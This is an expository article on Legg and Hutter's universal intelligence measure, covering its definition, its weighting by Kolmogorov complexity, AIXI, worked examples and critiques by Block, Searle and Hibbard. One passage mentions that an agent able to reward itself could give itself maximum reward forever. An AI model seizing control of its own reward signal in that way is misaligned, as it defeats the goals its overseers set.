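# The Legg–Hutter universal intelligence measure and formal definitions of intelligence

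## What does it take to define intelligence for any machine?

Universal intelligence is a mathematical measure of how well an agent performs across every environment that a computer could simulate, with simple environments counting for more than complicated ones. An agent is anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes, such as a person, a rat or a chess program. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the measure, most fully in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted a definition that would make sense for any machine, including those unlike people. Nobody can compute the measure exactly, but researchers have built tests based on it. They still argue over whether it captures what people mean by intelligence.

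### Why human tests do not carry over

The French psychologist Alfred Binet produced the first modern intelligence test in 1905. It had thirty short tasks, such as counting coins or naming parts of the body, and Binet compared each child's result with those of other children of the same age. IQ scores still measure people relative to one another, because modern scoring fits results to a bell curve with a mean of 100.

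Machines have no such reference group. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, call the idea of an average machine ridiculous, because a programmer can build a machine with any computable behaviour, including one that fails easy questions and answers hard ones correctly. They also had an example, a program of about 960 lines that Sanghi and Dowe presented in 2003. It was a student project worth a quarter of a semester's work, and it scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. It could only continue number series and find the prefix or suffix that completes several words. On other question formats, it scored no better than random guessing. When a person does well on number series, psychologists can infer a good deal about how that person will do elsewhere, but they can't make the same inference about this program.

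The Turing test has a different fault, in that it requires a machine to imitate human traits that have little to do with intelligence. A machine passes Alan Turing's imitation game if human judges cannot tell it from a person in typed conversation, so it has to feign typing errors and hide how fast it does arithmetic. Legg and Hutter mention a human who failed a version of the test because a judge thought nobody could know so much about Shakespeare. The test also gives only a pass or fail, which is little help in comparing two machines that both fail.

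Research on animals offered a better model. Experimenters can't explain a task to a rat, so they reward the behaviour they want with food and watch how quickly the rat learns it. The method requires no language and assumes very little about the subject. It doesn't separate the ability to work out what the task is from the ability to solve it, but Legg and Hutter accepted that limitation for the sake of generality.

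### Seventy definitions and one sentence

If existing tests assume a human subject, a definition that covers any machine needs another source. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about 70 informal definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Three features recur: intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it is related to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts when goals and environments change. Legg and Hutter combine these features into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

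This was not a neutral derivation. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005) had already used almost the same sentence, which appears as an entry in the 2007 collection. In the long paper, Legg and Hutter start from ten definitions that they picked for their similar perspective. The collection is therefore decent evidence that the sentence is mainstream, but weaker evidence that it is what the 70 definitions have in common. Legg and Hutter themselves grant that no definition is objectively the correct one.

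Legg and Hutter also discuss definitions that fit less well with their own. One, a statement signed by 52 experts, lists abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities, whatever they are, which leaves room for abilities that humans lack. They set aside "the ability to carry on abstract thinking" because it only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking. They openly reject definitions that include efficiency, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's, in which intelligence is the optimal use of limited resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller.

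### Agents, environments and a coin game

The sentence has three parts to formalise: an agent, an environment and a goal. Legg and Hutter borrowed the standard framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The history is the record of everything so far. An agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history. An environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.

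The definition doesn't need a separate symbol for the goal, because the agent's task is always to collect reward and the environment determines what earns it. A chess environment, for example, might give a reward only for a win.

Legg and Hutter's example is the Two Coins game. In each round, the player guesses how many heads (0, 1 or 2) will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is $1 or $0. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and the other two outcomes a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is to guess 1 every round, which earns an average of 50 cents per round. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in only 32%, so a player who keeps guessing 1 earns half as much on average as one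 who guesses 2. An agent that counts heads and changes its guess accordingly does well in both versions, which is the sort of adaptability that the informal definition is about.

The framework judges an agent only by its behaviour, and the philosopher Ned Block had already objected to all purely behavioural criteria for intelligence. He argued that a machine consisting only of a gigantic look-up table of questions and answers could pass the Turing test, yet it seems to have no intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care how a machine is built, because one that succeeds in a huge range of environments has the property they want. Their reply is consistent, but it is a choice, and anyone who thinks intelligence lies in how a machine arrives at an answer will reject the definition.

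### Which environments, and how simple is each?

Legg and Hutter wanted "a wide range of environments" to mean the largest class they could get, but the class of all possible rules μ is too large. Most such rules have no finite description, so no computer could run them. They therefore kept only the computable environments, those for which some program can calculate the probabilities of the next observation and reward from the history. These environments can still involve chance. For example, a very short program can give the probability of each side of a coin as one half, even though no program can print the exact results of a typical endless run of flips. They argue that no known law of physics, including quantum theory, is incomputable in this sense.

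Talk of programs requires a machine to run them on. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a universal Turing machine is one that can imitate every other, much as a laptop with the right emulator can play games for an old console. The universal machine that one settles on is the reference machine, in effect a choice of programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program p that makes the reference machine U print it:

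K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

A string of a trillion zeros has very low complexity despite its length, because a short loop can print it. A string of a trillion random bits generally has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program that saves more than ten bits. An environment's complexity is likewise determined by the shortest program that describes it.

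No algorithm can compute K in general, which is a serious drawback. Searching for shorter programs can lower an estimate of K, but some candidates keep running, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever finish.

A string's complexity depends on the choice of reference machine, because the same string may have a short program in one language and a long one in another. The invariance theorem bounds this difference. Suppose a 1,000-bit program lets machine B imitate machine A. Any program for A then runs on B with 1,000 extra bits, so no string's complexity on B exceeds its complexity on A by more than that, however long the string. Chaitin (1982), in *Gödel's Theorem and Information*, compares the choice of machine to the choice of origin in a coordinate system. The comparison is fair for a string with a complexity of a billion bits, but a shift of 1,000 bits can completely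 change how strings rank when their complexities are only a few dozen bits.

Simplicity matters here because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests implicitly rely on it. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, which is the right answer only if simple rules are preferred. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four terms, but its fifth term is 58.

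In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) expressed Occam's razor in terms of probabilities. He defined the probability of a string as the chance that a universal machine, given random coin flips as its program, produces output beginning with that string. A particular 10-bit program has probability 1 in 1,024, and each further bit halves the chance, so short programs dominate. The result is a universal mixture, written ξ, which averages over all computable hypotheses and gives the simple ones the most weight. If the data so far are 01010101, the programs that would have printed something else are ruled out. "Repeat 01" outweighs nearly all the remaining programs, so the mixture predicts 0.

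Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, bounds the mixture's total prediction error. The error at each step is calculated by subtracting from 1 the probability that the mixture gave to the bit that came next, then squaring the result. Over the whole of any infinite computable sequence, these errors add up to at most about 0.35 times the sequence's complexity. If a 100-bit program generates the sequence, the mixture can give the correct next bit a probability of one half or less at most 138 times.

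### AIXI and the road to the measure

Hutter then extended the predictor to an agent that acts, called AIXI. In the extended mixture, each program receives the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. AIXI considers every program that fits its history, gives shorter programs more weight, looks ahead through every possible course of events, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, because the mixture is uncomputable. Hutter also shows that no agent that acts can have a guarantee as strong as the one for prediction, since a single bad action can permanently cut off reward. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from AIXI as the ideal agent, so AIXI gets the highest possible score by design, and we learn nothing new about it from that score.

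The ideas behind the Legg–Hutter measure developed over more than forty years. Solomonoff first presented the theory at a Caltech conference in 1960, according to History of Information's *Solomonoff Begins Algorithmic Information Theory*, and published it in two parts in 1964. In 1982 Chaitin ended a paper on the limits of mathematical proof with a list of research directions, including formal definitions of intelligence. In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado introduced the C-test, a set of sequence puzzles whose difficulty they calculated from a computable variant of K.

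The first version of Hutter's theory, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, followed in 2000. By 2003 Hutter had stated an "intelligence order relation", in which one agent is at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward under the mixture is at least as high after every possible history. This leaves many pairs of agents unranked, because each may do better after some histories. Legg and Hutter replaced the relation with a single number, a sum over all computable environments. A two-page conference paper stated the informal definition in 2005, and *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) set out the mathematics in eight pages. The collection of definitions came out in June 2007. The long paper followed in December, together with a short survey of other proposals, *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007).

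### A definition is not yet a test

Legg and Hutter defend a measure that nobody can compute by comparing it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no regularity that would allow a program to compress it significantly. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a battery of statistical tests, knowing that a sequence might pass them all and still have a hidden pattern. The digits of π look random to the usual tests, though a short program prints them, so defining randomness as passing those tests would make π random. Legg and Hutter conclude that one should define the concept as cleanly as possible and then look for better tests of it. The same problem arises with intelligence, since the 960-line IQ program did well on IQ tests without having the intelligence they were meant to measure.

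I think the argument is sound within its scope, but it doesn't provide a practical way to measure intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, who later designed their own interactive test, observe that having a definition of intelligence doesn't mean one can use it to evaluate anything. They would like to start with a definition, then find a feasible way to measure intelligence, and only then build systems to be measured. The comparison with randomness is also imperfect. Changing the reference machine never changes which infinite sequences are random, because the definition of randomness tolerates any fixed number of extra bits. The intelligence measure has no such tolerance, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents is rated more intelligent.

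## How does the Legg–Hutter measure turn performance into one number?

The Legg–Hutter score is a weighted sum. For each computable environment, one takes the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there and multiplies it by a weight, which is smaller the more complex the environment is. Adding up the results over all environments gives the agent's universal intelligence, written Υ (upsilon):

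Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ in the class. The value V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Legg and Hutter had to make several choices to reach this formula, and some of them affect which agents rank higher.

### Why rewards, and how to add them up

Legg and Hutter use a reward signal, like the food in animal experiments, to convey a goal to an agent. They considered building the goal into the agent, but then the agent would have only one goal. Explaining the goal in words would rule out every agent without language.

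Judging agents by reward misses intelligence that they cannot act on. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), discusses the physicist Stephen Hawking disconnected from his wheelchair and talking computer. Hawking could then have achieved very little, but he would obviously still have been intelligent. Legg and Hutter hold that nobody could observe intelligence that has no goal, and that such intelligence would make no practical difference. But a low Υ can then mean either that an agent is incapable or that it is capable and doesn't care about reward.

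Rewards also arrive at different times. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another spends 80 cycles exploring, earning an average of 0.2 per cycle, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent is ahead 90 to 36. The explorer catches up at cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles it leads 936 to 900. Which agent did better depends on how much later rewards should count.

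Reinforcement learning usually uses geometric discounting, which multiplies a reward i cycles ahead by γ^i, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as 0.42 if it is ten cycles away and about 0.004 if it is 100 cycles away, so an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter rejected this method because, whatever the value of γ, some tasks require planning further ahead. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They also wanted a single measure, and geometric discounting would give a different one for each γ. They preferred a discount of 1/i², under which an agent looks ahead in proportion to its age, much as a person of 30 might plan for the next 30 years.

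Legg and Hutter eventually chose the simpler option of admitting only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, whatever the agent does. Every sum of rewards is then finite, every value lies between 0 and 1, and the formula needs no discount. Without some restriction, an agent's value may be undefined. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of an environment that alternates rewards of −1 and +1 forever, so the running total never converges.

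The restriction doesn't solve the problem of timing. The Two Coins game pays up to $1 in every round forever, so it breaks the restriction, and a version that satisfies it has to pay less and less. If a correct guess in round k earns 2^(−k), the first ten rounds offer 99.9% of the total reward, so a player who needs 20 rounds to notice that the coins are biased gains almost nothing from it. If a correct guess earns 1/(k(k+1)) instead, nearly 5% of the reward is still available after 20 rounds. Both versions belong to the class, each with its own weight.

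Legg counts this as an advantage, because the class in effect includes every possible preference between early and late rewards. Nobody has to pick a value for γ, but the choice of weights still determines how much patience counts, because that depends on the weight given to environments that reward it.

### Which environments count, and for how much

Limiting the class to computable environments makes tests possible. It also helps because, as Legg and Hutter point out, most of the excluded environments would be infinitely complex, with little structure for an agent to learn. They call the computable environments the largest reasonable class.

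There are infinitely many environments, so the weights have to shrink to keep the total score finite. If every environment had the same weight, an agent that earned 0.01 in each would have the same infinite score as one that earned 0.9 in each. Each bit of a program can take two values, so Legg and Hutter halve the weight for every extra bit. They also choose a reference machine on which no program is the beginning of a longer program. Together, these choices guarantee that the weights add up to no more than 1, so Υ is never more than 1 either. Many other sets of weights would also give finite scores, but Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor.

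Grading environments by complexity is different from grading them by difficulty. Legg and Hutter call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex, and a complex environment can have a simple solution. Their example is an environment with intricate relationships between actions and observations that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Describing it takes a long program, yet an agent that does nothing performs perfectly. They agree that it is tempting to equate complexity with difficulty, and they quote the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, who describes general intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity.

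Legg and Hutter nevertheless weight environments by complexity, because Occam's razor concerns which description of the world is more likely to be true, and being easy to act on doesn't make a description more likely. The environment that always gives reward doesn't affect the ranking, since it adds the same amount to every agent's score. Legg is less firm in his thesis, where he grants that weighting environments by their simplest good solution may have some merit. He notes that some prediction algorithms do something similar when they combine the advice of several "experts" and trust the simpler ones more, and that these algorithms can work well in practice.

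### A worked example with three environments

Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A specialist performs perfectly in the most complex one and poorly in the others, while a generalist does moderately well in all three.

| Shortest program | Weight | Specialist's value | Added to specialist's score | Generalist's value | Added to generalist's score |
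|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.6 | 0.150 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.6 | 0.019 |
| Total | | | 0.106 | | 0.244 |

The generalist scores more than twice as much. Perfect play in the 5-bit environment adds only 0.031 to the specialist's score, and the specialist could gain the same amount by improving from 0.2 to 0.325 in the 2-bit environment. Nobody can write out the real table, because it has infinitely many rows and no algorithm can compute K in general. But we can still reason about which of two agents would do better in most of the heavily weighted rows.

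### How simple agents rank

Legg and Hutter apply this reasoning to a series of agents to check that the formula ranks them sensibly. They begin with an agent that acts at random. It scores above zero because some environments give rewards whatever the agent does, but it can't exploit even the most obvious regularity. They expect it to score lowest of all agents that aren't trying to do badly.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also gets a very low score. It does extremely well in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone had changed the rules, Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, but Deep Blue would have been useless until its engineers reworked it.

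In his thesis, Legg imagines an agent that can learn to predict only two sequences, 0000… and 1111…. It fails nearly everywhere, yet he concludes that it scores higher than Deep Blue, because those two sequences have very short programs. He admits that most people would expect the reverse, but argues that a technical term needn't match everyday usage. Someone who feels "full of energy" on a spring morning, for example, doesn't mean quite what a physicist means by energy. The comparison is fair up to a point, but physicists kept their definition because it let them predict so much, and Υ would need to be similarly useful. Legg also accepted that, by this measure, AI had gone backwards when researchers turned from simple general systems to specialised ones.

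The next agent, a one-step learner, keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. In nine cycles out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. Legg and Hutter argue that almost every environment has some structure that this agent can use, so it should score higher than both the random agent and Deep Blue.

Legg and Hutter describe an alternating environment to show what the one-step learner misses. The agent has two actions, up and down, and observes nothing except its reward. The reward in cycle k is 2^(−k) if the action differs from the previous one, and zero otherwise. The best policy is to alternate, but the one-step learner cannot discover this because its table doesn't record its previous action. Legg and Hutter therefore introduce an agent whose table covers the last two actions, observations and rewards. This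 agent can learn to alternate, provided its table ignores the exact size of past rewards, which shrink every cycle and so never repeat.

In their other example, a playground slide, an agent needs more than memory to do well. An agent that rests at the bottom in cycle k earns 2^(−k−4). Climbing earns nothing, but in the next cycle the agent slides down whatever it does, and sliding down in cycle k earns 2^(−k). An agent that always rests earns 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 and so on, a total of 1/16. An agent that climbs in every odd-numbered cycle earns 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, a total of 1/3, which is more than five times as much. Both learners consider only the next reward, so they rest, and they climb only by accident. A two-step planner, which adds up its estimates of the next two rewards before choosing, will climb.

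The totals for the slide are exact, but the step from one environment to Υ is informal. Legg and Hutter argue that each agent in the series generalises the one before it and so does better "in general", which is plausible but unproven. An agent with a two-step table has more entries to fill, so where one step of memory is enough, it may learn more slowly and earn less. The one-step learner can even do worse than the random agent. If it starts with all its estimates at zero and breaks ties with a coin toss, then in the alternating environment it tends to repeat whichever action first earned a reward, which earns nothing there.

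Legg and Veness (2011) state in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that one can show the measure orders simple adaptive agents sensibly, which is a stronger claim than these arguments support. Legg and Hutter (2007) are more careful about complicated agents, and acknowledge that it is usually difficult to establish which of two has the higher score. They are also unsure how people would score. They suggest that a person's score might not be that high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

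### Why AIXI has the highest score

The top of the ranking is a different matter, because there Legg and Hutter have a proof. It depends on the fact that the infinite sum equals the agent's value in a single environment, the universal mixture ξ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ) = V(π, ξ)

The three environments in the table above show why. Suppose a lottery puts the agent in the 2-bit environment with probability 1/4, in the 3-bit environment with probability 1/8 and in the 5-bit environment with probability 1/32. The remaining probability, 19/32, goes to an environment that never pays any reward. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in. The generalist's expected reward is 1/4 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.6 + 1/32 × 0.6, or 0.244, which equals its score. The mixture is the same kind of lottery over all computable environments. Legg and Hutter stated the equation in their 2006 paper and attributed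 it to the linearity of V, meaning that the value of a weighted mixture is the weighted sum of the values.

Once the score is an expected reward in one environment, the best agent is the one that maximises it, which is how Hutter had defined AIXI. In the lottery, such an agent would start by giving the 2-bit environment the most weight. If it then saw something that this environment never produces, it would rule that environment out. If the other two fitted the evidence equally well, it would treat the 3-bit environment as four times as likely as the 5-bit one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes Υ as a measure of performance in decision making that relies on a particular kind of Bayesian thinking. The equation reflects this, because its weights act as the probabilities that an ideal decision-maker would assign before seeing anything.

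To reach this result, Legg first removes the discounting of future rewards from Hutter's original AIXI and restricts the agent to environments with bounded reward. Hibbard (2014) notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI has the maximum score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. Under these conditions, AIXI's score is an upper limit for every future machine, however powerful its hardware. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, still treat universal AI as the theoretical endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

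*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines both ends of the scale, using a version of the measure with explicit discounting. No agent can score exactly 1, because one computable environment never gives any reward, and no agent can score exactly 0, because another always gives the maximum. The lowest-scoring agent is a counterpart of AIXI that tries to minimize its reward. It must understand its environment as well as AIXI does, so a score near the bottom of the scale is as hard to get as one near the top. The paper also shows that no computable agent reaches the highest or lowest achievable score.

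### Is good behaviour enough?

When Legg and Hutter presented their work at several conferences, the most common objection was that an equation obviously cannot define intelligence. None of these critics explained why. Almost as many people said that the definition was obviously right and already well known. Legg and Hutter accept that the equation follows fairly directly from treating intelligence as success in reinforcement learning and adding Occam's razor, so the more serious objections concern those assumptions.

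The best-known example is Ned Block's look-up table, which Legg and Hutter would accept as intelligent if it succeeded widely enough. A theorem of Leike and Hutter makes the problem more concrete. It considers an agent that uses a table to copy the actions AIXI would choose in the first k cycles, then repeats an arbitrary action forever. If k is large enough, this agent's score is as close to AIXI's as one likes. Their proof uses discounting, but the idea also works for the original measure, because AIXI's expected total reward is finite and so only a negligible part of it is left after some cycle.

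Nobody could build such a table. With ten possible percepts in each cycle, covering 100 cycles would take about 10^100 entries, and there is no general method for finding out what AIXI would do. But the theorem shows that an agent can have a near-perfect Υ even if it eventually stops responding to its environment. This is a worse result than Block's example suggests, because the table doesn't behave intelligently for ever, and its score hardly changes when it stops. The problem comes less from judging agents by behaviour than from counting rewards so that their total is finite. Legg and Hutter mention David Dowe's proposal to exclude such tables from the Turing test by requiring a compressed representation of the subject matter. A similar condition on Υ would work, but checking it would mean looking inside the agent, which they wanted to avoid.

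The philosopher John Searle objects that a system can perform well without understanding what it is doing. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for replying to questions in Chinese, and gives perfect replies without understanding any of them. Legg and Hutter respond that if understanding makes no difference to performance, it has no practical importance, and they are not sure how one would even define it. If it does make a difference, Υ already measures it in part, because Υ covers performance in all well-defined situations.

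This is an adequate reply from people who want to build capable machines, but it doesn't refute Searle, who never denied that the room would give good answers. The suggestion that Υ partly measures understanding also adds little, because Υ partly measures anything that helps an agent perform, such as a good memory.

Legg and Hutter treat consciousness, emotion, free will and creativity in the same way. They expect creativity to help an agent adapt to challenging environments, and leave open whether emotion does. They don't deny that any of these exist, but two agents that behave identically get the same score even if only one is conscious. Υ therefore can't show whether a machine has experiences, and they don't propose using it for that.

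### Are the assumptions about the world too strong?

Other critics accepted the behavioural approach but doubted the restrictions on environments. A designer can easily make a chess program keep its total reward below 1, but there seems to be no reason why such a limit should apply to the universe. Legg and Hutter reply that reward is an interpretation of what happens, like the pain a person feels on touching something hot, and not something the universe provides. A more accurate model would separate the agent, the environment, and a goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent. The limit would then apply to the goal system and not to the physical world. Legg and Hutter include the goal system in the environment only to keep the mathematics simple. They don't put it inside the agent, because a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward for ever, like a person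 taking drugs.

This reply answers the objection as the critics put it, since whoever sets a goal can also scale the rewards, but it doesn't help with goals that have no natural end. Suppose someone wants a machine to keep a hospital running, and every day matters equally. No environment in the class can express that goal, because equal daily rewards would eventually add up to more than 1. An environment can only approximate it by making later days count for less.

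The requirement that environments be computable drew a similar complaint, since physics might be uncomputable. Some people believe it must be, for instance because they think free will requires it. Legg and Hutter answer that no known physical law is uncomputable. This is true even of the laws governing chaotic systems, which can be extremely hard to simulate, and quantum computers, which solve some problems faster than ordinary computers but none that an ordinary computer could never solve. If someone did discover an uncomputable process, researchers would probably extend the theory of computation to include it, and could then rebuild the measure on the new theory.

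Their last point is the strongest because it doesn't depend on what physicists may find. Every law of physics known so far is computable, so even if the universe turned out to be uncomputable, a computable model would still be extremely accurate in a huge range of situations. An agent that copes with a wide range of computable environments would most likely cope with that universe too. The assumption is therefore fairly safe as a claim about physics. It doesn't concern the time or memory an agent needs for its own calculations, which the formula leaves out.

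## Why should simple environments count for more?

Υ favours simple environments so steeply that a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. This preference for very short programs needs its own argument. The total weight must be finite, so infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight, but a measure could still give most of its weight to environments of around 1,000 bits, as long as the weights eventually fell towards zero fast enough.

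### Guessing with little evidence

Legg and Hutter consider an agent in an unfamiliar environment, where it has only a few observations and too many hypotheses fit them. For example, the formula that continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58 can be written as 2k + 2(k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4). The product of the brackets is zero for the first four terms, so any number c can replace the 2 before the brackets without changing those terms. The fifth term is then 10 + 24c, which can be any number. The data can't rule out any of these continuations, so the agent needs a preference that doesn't come from the data, usually Occam's razor.

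An agent can apply Occam's razor correctly and still lose. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will be saying yes every time, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter therefore want a measure that rewards good use of the razor on average, even if it sometimes leads to failure. Weighting environments by simplicity does this here because the rule "yes wins the note" has a shorter program than the same rule with a shooting in round 13. The environment that favors the player who notices the pattern therefore gets more weight.

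This supports some preference for simplicity, but not specifically halving the weight with each extra bit. Weights that shrank to a third would favour simple environments too. The best case for halving is that it follows from choosing programs by coin flips. As *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* points out, a tester who picks a program's bits at random needs no explicit weights, because each extra bit already halves the chance of drawing that program.

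### The No Free Lunch theorem

Some critics, such as Bruce Edmonds, thought that the "No Free Lunch" theorem, published by Wolpert and Macready in 1997, made universal intelligence impossible. According to the theorem, all methods for finding the best of many options do equally well on average when all possible problems are weighted equally, provided the methods never try the same option twice.

Suppose, for example, that an agent sees two bits and has to guess the third. If all eight possible sequences are equally likely, the third bit is as likely to be 0 as 1 whatever the first two are, so every way of guessing is right half the time. If 000 and 111 are instead twice as likely as each of the others, an agent that expects a repeated bit to repeat again is right 60% of the time, and one that expects it to change is right only 40% of the time.

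Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to Υ, because Υ doesn't weight environments equally. They are right, but the reply only shows that agents can have different scores. Weights that favoured 001 and 110 would also fall outside the theorem, and they would reverse the ranking of these two agents. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) make the stronger claim that a universal bias towards simplicity lets one algorithm succeed in all interesting problem domains. They describe a classification algorithm that performs well, under certain assumptions, on every problem with enough structure to be compressible. Their claim therefore depends on the interesting problems being the compressible ones.

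### How few environments decide the score?

A finite list of environments fixes every agent's score to within any margin of error ε, however small. The proof takes two lines:

1. List the environments in order of complexity. Their weights add up to no more than 1, so there is some number N such that all the weights after the Nth add up to less than ε.
2. Every value lies between 0 and 1, so everything after the Nth environment adds less than ε to any agent's score.

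An agent could therefore be built to maximise its weighted reward over the N environments on the list and ignore the rest. AIXI can't collect more than this agent from the list, and it collects less than ε elsewhere, so its lead is smaller than ε. Yet the tuned agent may be helpless in every other environment.

Small advantages in simple environments can also outweigh large losses in complex ones. An agent that earns 0.1 more than its rival in one 10-bit environment gains more than it would lose by scoring 0 in a hundred 20-bit environments where the rival scores 1. Hibbard (2009), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, worries that such an advantage could be pure luck. A weak agent might happen to choose well in the first few cycles of some very simple environments, and a better agent might never make up the difference in harder ones.

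A finite list can still be very long. A typical string of a billion random bits needs a program of slightly more than a billion bits, because the program must also specify where the string ends. An environment that displays one such string has almost no weight, but there are about 2^1,000,000,000 of them. If specifying the end takes 30 extra bits, together they weigh roughly as much as a single 30-bit environment. To get the error well below that weight, the list would have to include most of them, and an agent tuned to it would be extraordinarily versatile.

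The definition can survive this objection, which applies to any weights with a finite total over infinitely many environments, whether or not they favour simplicity. It does make the size of a gap between two scores hard to interpret, since a tiny gap may reflect a large difference in performance in complex environments. The objection is much more serious for a test, which can use only a limited sample of environments. If short programs dominate the sample, a developer can prepare an agent for them, much as the 960-line program was prepared for IQ questions. Legg and Hutter anticipated part of this problem, warning that if a tester works through the programs from short to long, the agent's memory has to be reset so that it can't learn the order.

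### Hibbard's case for constraining the machine

Hibbard's main result shows how badly a poor choice of reference machine can distort the measure. For any environment, such as chess, Hibbard constructs a universal machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces that environment. Programs that begin with between one and n zeros, followed by a 1, never halt. A program that begins with n + 1 zeros runs as it would on an ordinary machine with those zeros removed. The machine is still universal, but chess now has a weight of 1/2, and with n = 10 all other environments together weigh less than 0.001. Every agent's score is therefore half its value at chess plus less than 0.001, which would put Deep Blue close to the top of the scale.

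Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves that no single deterministic environment can measure intelligence, because an agent that ignores everything it receives can match any other deterministic agent there by repeating that agent's actions. For example, if a chess environment always answers the same moves in the same way, an agent that can't play chess could replay one winning game forever without looking at the board.

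Hibbard concludes that the measure needs a constraint on the machine. Legg and Hutter had mentioned limiting its complexity as a possible constraint, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* later repeated the suggestion of choosing the machine with the fewest states. The objection damages the definition because the formula has no definite meaning until someone specifies a machine, though how much the choice matters among reasonable machines is a separate question.

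Hibbard also doubts that short programs deserve more weight. In Solomonoff's theory of prediction, programs are possible explanations of the data, and Occam's razor favours short ones. In an intelligence test, programs are the environments the agent must deal with, and longer ones are harder, so arguably they should count for more. This is a fair criticism of the measure as a test, but less so of Υ as an expected reward, because someone who wants to know how well an agent will do in an unknown world should weight each world by how likely it is, however easy it may be. In an extended version of his paper from December 2008, Hibbard grants that one may want to weight environments by their probability, and that the weights must approach zero in any case if there are infinitely many environments.

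Hibbard's complaint about time is weaker. If every environment discounts rewards on the same schedule, agents will earn almost nothing in very complex environments, because the rewards lose their value before the agents can learn how to get them. He suggests giving different environments different schedules, but the original measure already does this, since each environment in its class has its own timing of rewards.

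### A finite world where all agents tie

Hibbard bases his alternative on an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the universe contains no more than 10^90 bits of information. If so, one can describe the universe as a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed number of internal states. At each step, the machine takes the agent's action, moves to a new state, and returns an observation and a reward.

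Hibbard's version of the measure includes only machines whose number of states lies between a lower and an upper limit. Each size has a total weight, divided equally among all machines of that size. The lower limit prevents a few tiny environments from dominating. With two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are about 10^32 machines with ten states, so no single one matters much. The upper limit makes the class finite, so the weights don't have to shrink as machines get larger, and larger environments can count for more than smaller ones.

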